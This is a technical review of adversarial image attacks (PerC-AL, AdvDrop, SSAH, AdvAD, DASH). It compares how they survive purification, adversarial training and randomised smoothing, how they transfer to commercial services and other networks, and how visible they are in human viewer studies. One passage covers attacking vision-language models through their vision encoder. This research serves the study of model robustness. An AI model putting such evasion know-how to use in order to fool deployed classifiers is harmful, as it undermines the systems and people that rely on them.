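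The results differ much more under diffusion purification. AdvDrop is about 27 points above the AdvAD-X baseline and PerC-AL about 15, but SSAH is less than one point above it. Purification appears to have removed nearly all of SSAH's effect.

Perturbation size only partly explains how well the attacks survive. AdvDrop made the largest changes of the three attacks and survived best. But SSAH's perturbations were larger than PerC-AL's and survived worse, and AdvAD nearly matched AdvDrop's average with a third of its norm. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvAD's changes are harder to remove because they are spread more evenly over the image. In their tests of JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, AdvAD did best at most strengths.

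### White-box attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

In the next test, the attacks could use the defended classifiers' gradients. The Inception v3 in the table was trained on adversarial images made against other networks, a method intended mainly to counter transfer attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | Swin | ConvNeXt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 99.9% | 46.1% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 40.3% |
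| AdvDrop | 93.7% | 72.4% | 31.2% | 37.3% | 58.7% |
| SSAH | 91.2% | 84.6% | 16.8% | 47.4% | 60.0% |
| AdvAD | 98.9% | 79.3% | 60.2% | 62.7% | 75.3% |

SSAH and AdvDrop were almost level on average, but SSAH did better on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, while AdvDrop did better on the other two networks. PerC-AL fooled Inception v3 on nearly every image, but its success rates on the two newer networks were only 7.0% and 8.2%. Most of these successes may be photographs that the classifiers got wrong anyway.

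Default settings probably lowered PerC-AL's success rates here, as they seem to have done on undefended networks. Its 46.1% on ResNet-50 is otherwise hard to reconcile with its near-perfect success in Rony and colleagues' tests, which included adversarially trained versions of that network. The table of success rates also doesn't show how large the perturbations were, so an attack could have fooled a defended classifier by making conspicuous changes, which these attacks are meant to avoid.

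### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Li and colleagues made their images by attacking only the underlying network, then ran 100 rounds of smoothing. The table gives error rates at three noise levels (σ) and the L2 norm of the perturbations at the lowest level.

| Images | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | L2 norm at σ = 0.25 |
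|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 17.3% | 30.3% | 46.8% | 0 |
| SSAH | 21.8% | 32.4% | 46.9% | 13.84 |
| AdvDrop | 25.2% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 5.97 |
| AdvAD | 28.2% | 36.8% | 50.4% | 2.41 |

PerC-AL is missing because it failed to attack in this setting. The other attacks had little effect. At the lowest noise level, AdvDrop raised the error rate by 7.9 percentage points and SSAH raised it by 4.5. At the highest, SSAH raised it by 0.1. However, heavy noise also makes the classifier wrong on nearly half of the unaltered photographs.

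SSAH's norm is about five times as large as on the ordinary ResNet-50 and corresponds to a typical change of about 9 levels per value. The wavelet penalty allows changes this large because it doesn't limit fine changes. SSAH made much larger changes than AdvDrop or AdvAD but still had the least effect.

### The conflict over transfer

SSAH transferred best in one set of tests and worst in another. In the first, Luo and colleagues made adversarial images against ResNet-152 and submitted them to three commercial image-recognition services, whose networks and training data they did not know. SSAH had the highest success rate on all three, from just under a fifth to well over a third. Its lead was clear on one service, less clear on another, and very small on the third.

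These samples were small. Luo and colleagues selected 200 photographs, but most of the reported percentages are consistent with totals of about 100 to 130 per service, presumably the photographs that the service had labelled correctly before the attack. With totals that small, SSAH's narrowest lead would be three photographs.

Li and colleagues tested whether adversarial images transfer between known networks. They made one set to attack ResNet-50 and another to attack MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, then tested each set on three other networks.

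| Made against | Attack | L2 norm | Success on MobileNet-V2 or ResNet-50 | Success on Inception v3 | Success on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SSAH | 2.65 | 15.5% | 20.4% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | AdvDrop | 3.17 | 17.3% | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | PerC-AL | 2.05 | 22.4% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 8.17 | 41.4% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | SSAH | 2.18 | 7.7% | 19.8% | 11.6% |
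| MobileNet-V2 | AdvDrop | 3.16 | 9.7% | 22.7% | 15.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | PerC-AL | 2.16 | 12.7% | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | PGD | 8.29 | 29.9% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

In all six tests, SSAH did worst, and PerC-AL did best of the three perceptual attacks. PerC-AL's rates are much higher than the 1% to 7% in Zhao and colleagues' test, but the two studies may have measured success differently. Zhao and colleagues left out photographs that any of the networks already mislabelled. If Li and colleagues counted such photographs as successes, part of each rate is the receiving network's own error. This would explain why the three attacks' rates on Inception v3 are so similar, at 19.8% to 23.8%, whichever network the images came from.

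Different perturbation budgets could explain much of the conflict. When testing the commercial services, Luo and colleagues again limited each pixel change to 8 levels. SSAH's changes to ImageNet photographs normally stay well below that limit, so they could have run it more strongly than usual. PerC-AL and AdvDrop normally exceed the limit, so it would have weakened both. Li and colleagues ran all three attacks at their default settings, and SSAH's typical change was under two levels.

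Larger changes transfer better. PGD had by far the highest rates in the table, with norms above 8. When Li and colleagues gave AdvAD fewer steps, the norm of its changes grew from 1.06 to 7.21 and its success on MobileNet-V2 rose from 18.3% to 44.3%. SSAH would have had a similar advantage on the commercial services if it used most of its 8-level allowance, but this is a guess because the published results don't include the norms of those images.

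However, differences in perturbation size cannot explain SSAH's low transfer rates in Li and colleagues' own tests. Against MobileNet-V2, the SSAH and PerC-AL perturbations had almost identical norms, 2.18 and 2.16, yet PerC-AL transferred better to all three networks, by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

SSAH's feature loss needs no labels, which helps an attacker who knows little about the target. Luo and colleagues made perturbations for ImageNet photographs using networks trained only on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with a limit of 10 levels. These fooled ImageNet classifiers 17% to 19% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for random noise and 10% to 15% for GD-UAP, which applies one fixed perturbation to every image. Neither baseline adapts to the individual photograph, so the test shows that SSAH works across datasets but doesn't compare it with a strong rival.

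### Are fine changes to blame?

SSAH may be vulnerable to defences because it confines its changes to fine detail. JPEG compression discards fine patterns first, and many denoisers smooth them away, while ordinary classifiers can usually recognise a picture without them.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings are mixed. They cite Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*) among the evidence that high-frequency signals can largely determine a network's predictions even though people barely perceive them. This supports hiding an attack in fine detail. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*) found that coarse perturbations are especially effective against defended classifiers but much easier to see. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021, *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial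 Robustness*) found that adversarial perturbations are not confined to either high or low frequencies.

These findings are compatible if the frequencies most useful to an attack depend on the classifier. An ordinary network may respond strongly to fine patterns that a defended network has learned to ignore. An attack free to use any frequency can adapt, but SSAH cannot, because its penalty is the same for every classifier. Its results under randomised smoothing fit this account, since it made very large changes to fine detail there with little effect.

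Other results fit this pattern less well. SSAH succeeded on 84.6% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, more than AdvDrop or PerC-AL, so fine changes can fool some defended classifiers. AdvDrop survived purification best, even though it removes more high-frequency than low-frequency information. But coarse changes seem to make up a much larger share of AdvDrop's perturbation than of SSAH's, and they may be the part that survives.

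The feature loss is another possible cause. It can stop acting early, which may leave SSAH's images close to the boundary between labels, where a slight disturbance restores the right one. One could separate the two explanations by running SSAH with and without the wavelet penalty, matching the L2 norms, and putting both sets of images through the same purifiers. Luo and colleagues compared the two versions on image quality and white-box success, but they tested only the full attack against defences.

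### Combining pixel-norm attacks

The results for *DASH* (released in 2025 as DAASH, then presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026) suggest that a blend of older attacks, most of them based on pixel norms, can survive defences without using a colour or frequency constraint. The ImageNet test used the adversarially trained classifier alone and with four kinds of image preprocessing: JPEG, total variation minimisation (TVM, a denoiser), NRP, and a combination of several methods.

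| Attack | No processing | JPEG | TVM | Combination | NRP | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 88.4% | 98.2% | 76.0% | 63.7% | 0.978 |
| AdvAD | 89.2% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 0.713 |
| DASH | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 0.965 |

Carlini-Wagner had the best SSIM but lost the most effectiveness under NRP. It stopped as soon as the label changed, whereas DASH keeps lowering the correct label's probability after that point. *DASH* gives this as the reason its images survive processing, although they look slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues' larger confidence margin had a similar effect. Some of the differences between PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH may also come from how far past the decision boundary each attack goes.

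On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, DASH's success rate averaged about 99% with and without processing, against 62% to 63% for AdvAD. However, AdvAD limits every pixel change, by default to 8 levels, while DASH can use Carlini-Wagner, which has no such limit. This difference may matter a great deal against a classifier trained to resist small changes. DASH still had the higher SSIM, at about 0.93 against 0.83 for AdvAD.

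Most of DASH's gain from repeated blending comes from the second round. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, one round gave an average success rate of 51.88% and an SSIM of 0.985. Two rounds raised the success rate to 99.49% and lowered SSIM to 0.946, and five rounds gave 99.98% and 0.929.

The supplement to *DASH* also reports transfer between four adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifiers, three convolutional networks and one transformer. DASH's average was about 10 to 13 percentage points above AdvAD's for images made using three of the four classifiers. For images made using the fourth, AdvAD was slightly ahead, at 63.70% against 63.14%.

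AdvAD beat PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH on average against adversarially trained classifiers, but this is weak evidence that DASH would also beat them. The DASH tests did not include those three attacks, and AdvAD behaved very differently in the two studies.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems describe a picture in words instead of choosing from a list of labels. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks four open models of this kind, which are versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. It applies I-FGSM only through the vision encoder, which turns the image into features. Each model then describes the altered image in one sentence, and a language model judges whether the attack has succeeded.

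I-FGSM limits only the size of each pixel change, so this experiment doesn't show how a colour, DCT or wavelet constraint would perform. SSAH would need the least adaptation because its loss already works on an encoder's features. AdvDrop would need a new loss. PerC-AL would need a new loss and another way to decide when the image had fooled the model, since there is no single label to check.

Resizing could also weaken SSAH. If a system halves a photograph's width and height by averaging 2 by 2 blocks before encoding it, most of an SSAH perturbation made at the original size would cancel out. An attacker who knew about the resizing could include it in the gradient calculation, but SSAH's penalty would then make the attack harder because it penalises the changes that survive resizing.

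## Do these constraints match what people see?

PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH are meant to make changes that people don't notice, but none of the papers that introduced them reports a test with human viewers. The "Perception study" section in Duan and colleagues' paper compares LPIPS distances for AdvDrop and PGD. Luo and colleagues rely mainly on FID, which they describe as generally consistent with human judgement, and Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on CIEDE2000, the colour distance that PerC-AL minimises. The papers otherwise offer only example pictures. The claim that people won't notice the changes therefore depends on how well CIEDE2000 predicts whether changes to single pixels are visible, and on whether people miss changes to fine detail.

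### A formula for patches, applied to pixels

CIEDE2000 comes from experiments in which people compared pairs of uniform colour samples. The CIE recommends it for samples that touch along one edge, lie on a medium-grey background in bright, daylight-like lighting, and cover at least four degrees of the viewer's field of vision. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 centimetres, a four-degree sample would be about 160 pixels wide, but PerC-AL applies the formula to each pixel separately.

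How visible a changed pixel is depends on its neighbours. Suppose an attack raises the blue value of every second pixel in a grey wall by 15 levels and lowers it by 15 in the others. The formula gives a large difference at every pixel, but from a normal distance the changes blend and the wall still looks grey. If the attack instead raises the blue value of every pixel by 15, the wall turns visibly blue. C2 is similar in both cases because it adds up the differences regardless of where they are.

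The same C2 can also come from a faint change across the whole image or an obvious change in a small area. In Zhao and colleagues' untargeted tests, 100 iterations of PerC-AL gave a mean C2 of 30.39. The table shows four ways to reach a C2 of 30 in an image of 299 by 299 pixels. The last column follows the guide to CIEDE2000 values in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*.

| Area changed | Difference at each changed pixel | Visibility |
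|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.1 | Imperceptible |
| 100 by 100 pixels | 0.3 | Imperceptible |
| 20 by 20 pixels | 1.5 | Visible on close examination |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 3.0 | Visible at a glance |

The last two rows probably overstate the visibility, since a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is only a quarter of a degree wide on that monitor. PerC-AL also tends to shrink such patches, but an average C2 cannot rule them out. The largest colour difference in each image would be more informative, but Zhao and colleagues report only the largest change in pixel value.

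The jumps that Sharma, Wu and Dalal found in the formula matter much less. For two near-greys of opposite hue that are one CIELAB unit apart, the jump is below 0.02, which is too small to see.

### S-CIELAB: blurring before comparing

In 1996, Xuemei Zhang and Brian Wandell proposed S-CIELAB, an extension of CIELAB that takes neighbouring pixels into account. They wanted to predict visible errors in printed pictures, which consist of dots too small to see individually. S-CIELAB compares two images in three steps:

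1. Split each image into a brightness channel, a red-green channel and a blue-yellow channel.
2. Blur each channel to imitate the detail that the eye loses at a given viewing distance. The colour channels get more blur than the brightness channel, and blue-yellow gets the most.
3. Convert the blurred images to CIELAB and compute the colour difference at each pixel. CIEDE2000 can also serve in this step.

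The alternating blue changes on the grey wall nearly vanish in the second step, while the even blue tint stays. An attack could minimise S-CIELAB instead of C2, because blurring has a simple gradient. It could then make larger changes as fine colour noise, which PerC-AL penalises in full. However, the images would be suited to one viewing distance, and S-CIELAB does not account for texture making a change harder to see.

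### How fine is fine detail?

SSAH and AdvDrop both depend on people being less sensitive to fine detail. Vision scientists measure this sensitivity by showing people stripes and lowering the contrast until the stripes disappear. If L₁ and L₂ are the amounts of light from the lightest and darkest parts, the contrast is

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

For stripes of each width, the contrast sensitivity function gives 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which people can see them. The fineness of the stripes is measured in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the field of vision.

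In good light, people are most sensitive to brightness patterns at roughly 3 to 5 cycles per degree, where they can see a contrast well below 1%. At 20 cycles per degree they need a contrast of a few percent, and beyond about 60 they see no stripes. Sensitivity to stripes that differ only in colour falls off at much lower frequencies.

The finest stripes in a digital image are one pixel wide, so one cycle of the pattern spans two pixels. How fine they look depends on the screen, the viewing distance and any enlargement.

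| How the image appears | Finest stripes, in cycles per degree |
|---|---|
| Phone with 460 pixels per inch, at 30 cm | 47 |
| Desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, at 60 cm | 20 |
| Same monitor, image enlarged four times | 5 |
| Same monitor, image enlarged ten times | 2 |

The same perturbation can therefore be almost invisible on a phone but close to the eye's peak sensitivity when someone zooms in on a monitor. This is a particular problem for the CIFAR results, because a CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide and would cover less than one degree on the desktop monitor, so people normally enlarge it. SSAH's low LF on these images shows that it barely changed their coarse component, but after enlargement even their finest detail is no longer fine to the eye.

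In tests by Li and colleagues, SSAH typically changed ImageNet photographs by a little under two levels. Stripes that alternate between two levels above mid-grey and two below have a contrast of about 3%. In a smooth area, they would be near the limit of visibility at 20 cycles per degree and clearly visible at 5. Real perturbations are less regular than stripes, which makes them somewhat harder to see. The wavelet penalty also permits coarser stripes, two pixels wide instead of one, if they fall across the block boundaries.

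Larger perturbations are more likely to be visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. Under randomised smoothing, SSAH's typical change grew to about nine levels. Stripes of that strength on mid-grey have a contrast of about 15%, which is visible in a smooth area even at 20 cycles per degree.

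### Texture as cover

Noise is harder to see in foliage than in a clear sky because of masking, the tendency of one pattern to hide another of similar fineness and direction. SSAH seems to benefit from masking. Li and colleagues amplified the perturbations in two photographs and found that the strength of both SSAH's and PerC-AL's changes was related to edges and texture. Neither SSAH nor the plain version of PerC-AL steers its changes towards these areas, which supports the idea that classifiers respond more strongly to changes there.

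Edges hide noise less reliably than texture does. An outline against the sky has a smooth area on one side, and any noise that spreads into it is easy to see. Heavily compressed JPEG photographs often have a fringe of such noise around sharp outlines.

AdvDrop has a different difficulty with texture, because it alters the detail that would help hide its changes. Someone who sees only the altered picture may not notice that a few hairs are missing from an animal's coat, but the coat may look blurred next to the original.

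### AdvDrop's grid

In the same amplified images, Li and colleagues saw an obvious grid in AdvDrop's perturbations, which they attribute to dividing the image into blocks for the DCT. Duan and colleagues chose blocks of 8 by 8 pixels partly for visual quality, since rounding causes larger distortions in larger blocks. But lines that repeat every eight pixels have a frequency of 5 cycles per degree on the desktop monitor, close to the frequency at which the eye is most sensitive to contrast.

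A gradual change in brightness shows how the grid can arise. Suppose an overcast sky near mid-grey brightens from left to right by a quarter of a level per pixel, or two levels per block. In each block, the coefficient of the coarsest horizontal pattern is about 4.6, so it rounds to zero if AdvDrop raises the quantization step for that pattern above about 9. The coefficients of finer patterns are smaller and round to zero at smaller steps. Each block then has a single brightness, and the sky jumps by two levels at every block boundary. The unwanted pattern has a contrast of about 1%, which people can see at 5 cycles per degree.

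This example assumes that the attack enlarges the relevant steps in the sky, which it does not have to do. The grid in the amplified images shows that the blocks leave a regular trace, but not that people can see it without amplification.

### Are the attacks really imperceptible?

In the master's thesis *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (University of California, Los Angeles), Quan (2020) tested this with 165 people recruited online. Each person saw 24 or 25 images, one at a time, and said whether someone had altered the image to fool an AI program. The set contained 20 original photographs and 800 adversarial versions, and each image received five judgements.

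The adversarial versions came from two attacks that don't use gradients. GenAttack searches by trial and error, modelled on biological evolution, and Quan ran it with the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original. The study did not include PerC-AL, AdvDrop or SSAH.

Reducing the norms generally made the changes harder to spot, but ranking the attacks by norm did not give the same order as ranking them by what people saw. GenAttack with the L2 norm achieved much smaller L2 distances than Boundary Attack, yet people found Boundary Attack's images at least as hard to identify. After more than 50,000 iterations, people could barely tell Boundary Attack's images from the originals. In one pair of examples, GenAttack's L2 distance was little more than a third of Boundary Attack's, but it left a discoloured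 patch on a squirrel's neck, which shows that a small total distance can include an obvious local change in colour.

Quan's second experiment, which is relevant to masking, compared ordinary L2 attacks with versions that weighted changes by 0.3 at edges, 0.5 in texture and 1 in smooth areas. Each of 21 volunteers saw 20 photographs alongside both altered versions and judged which version was closer to the original. They chose the weighted version in 52.1% of answers and the ordinary one in 16.9%, and could not decide in the rest.

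The weighted versions did better even though, after the same number of queries, their median L2 distance was larger in five of the six combinations of attack and network that Quan measured. Moving changes out of smooth areas therefore seems to help even when the total change grows. PerC-AL's texture variant is based on the same idea.

### A viewer study that includes AdvDrop

In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested AdvDrop on people, along with three attacks that move pixels or colours slightly instead of adding noise. Their own attack, SSTA, moves pixels only within the main object, while stAdv moves them throughout the picture. Chroma-Shift, by Aydin and colleagues, shifts colours.

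More than 20 people gave over 1,000 judgements on 50 ImageNet photographs. The original appeared on the left and an altered or identical copy on the right. People had 100 seconds for each image and could zoom in as far as they liked. The table shows how often they spotted a difference, along with three automatic scores.

| Attack | Difference spotted | LPIPS | FID | Mean squared change, in levels |
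|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSTA | 11% | 0.004 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Chroma-Shift | over 30% | 0.014 | 88.9 | 23.5 |
| AdvDrop | over 55% | 0.096 | 46.8 | 17.0 |
| stAdv | over 90% | 0.160 | 60.2 | 95.7 |

AdvDrop's changes were often visible under close inspection. Some of the 55% may be false alarms, since Aydin and colleagues' viewers called 13% of identical pairs distorted. AdvDrop also made unusually large changes in this study. Its mean squared change of 17.0 is about four levels per value, twice the typical change in Li and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50. People would probably have spotted fewer of its images if the changes had been as small as in those tests.

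The comparison with Chroma-Shift supports the idea behind PerC-AL. Chroma-Shift changed pixel values more than AdvDrop did, but people noticed its changes less, presumably because it left brightness unchanged. This evidence is indirect because Chroma-Shift uses neither CIEDE2000 nor PerC-AL's method.

FID was a poor guide to what people saw. Chroma-Shift had the worst FID of the four attacks, but people found it the second hardest to spot. Ranking the attacks by LPIPS gave the same order as the viewers did. Four attacks are too few to settle which score is better, but the result weakens the case for SSAH, whose clearest advantage over PerC-AL and AdvDrop is its low FID.

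### The same attack, nearly invisible or obvious

Other viewer studies did not test any of the three attacks, but they show how much the detection rate depends on the test. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced stAdv, 93 people saw an original and an altered image side by side for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In Liu and colleagues' study, people spotted stAdv over 90% of the time.

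The tests differed in the time allowed and the question asked, and may also have differed in attack strength. A slightly bent window frame can look realistic and still differ from the original. People who see an adversarial image usually have no original to compare it with, so Liu and colleagues' test is stricter than most real situations.

*Adversarial Camouflage*, a 2020 paper that Duan worked on before AdvDrop, showed its 130 participants one image at a time. They judged PGD images with changes of up to 16 levels "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time. Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study also saw the original image, and they noticed changes half that size in 39% of pairs.

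Short viewing times also favour attacks that make large but plausible changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested one attack that recolours parts of a photograph and another that alters its texture. Each pair of images appeared for three seconds, and 598 people picked the one that looked more realistic. They chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%.

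Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results for attacks of this general kind in *SCOOTER*. They collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people for about 3,000 real and 7,000 adversarial images. An attack counted as imperceptible if the average rating of how modified its images looked was within 0.2 points of the average for real images. Three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models all failed this test. These attacks can change a picture much more than PerC-AL does, so the result doesn't show that PerC-AL would fail too.

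### What a detection rate leaves out

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that describe pictures. Viewers sorted 25 altered and 25 unaltered images into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. With the lower limit, they also mislabelled more of the unaltered images. If viewers call nearly as many unaltered images "perturbed", the 27.4% may be mostly guesswork.

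In a second test, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a limit of 16 levels. They were told that half of the images were altered and asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, but all 40 were adversarial. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these rates must average 50% however visible the changes are. They rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice a change unprompted.

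Changes to a small area of an image can be obvious or almost invisible. *IAP* (2025) compared two attacks that alter only a patch of the picture. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and each saw 20 pairs of an original and an altered image. For each pair, they could label either image, both or neither as adversarial. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for the older attack, MPGD, and in 4.2% for IAP, which places and colours its patch to make it less visible. A single total such as C2 would not measure how well a patch is placed.

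### Testing PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH on people

Fazlija and colleagues argue that earlier viewer studies typically lacked safeguards such as attention checks and sample-size calculations. Their own participants first had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly, because people with impaired colour vision may miss changes that others see. This check would be essential when testing PerC-AL, which relies on colour more than AdvDrop or SSAH does.

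*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses a study design that could separate the visibility of an attack from its strength. Each participant judges ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. The unaltered versions give the rate of false alarms, and the others show how detection rises with the size of the change. For PerC-AL, AdvDrop and SSAH, the versions would have to differ in a setting suited to each attack, such as PerC-AL's confidence margin or AdvDrop's limit ε. Comparing the attacks at equal success rates would show which one people notice least. Using smooth and textured photographs, at original size and enlarged, would test whether SSAH's fine changes and AdvDrop's grid become visible where the contrast sensitivity function predicts.
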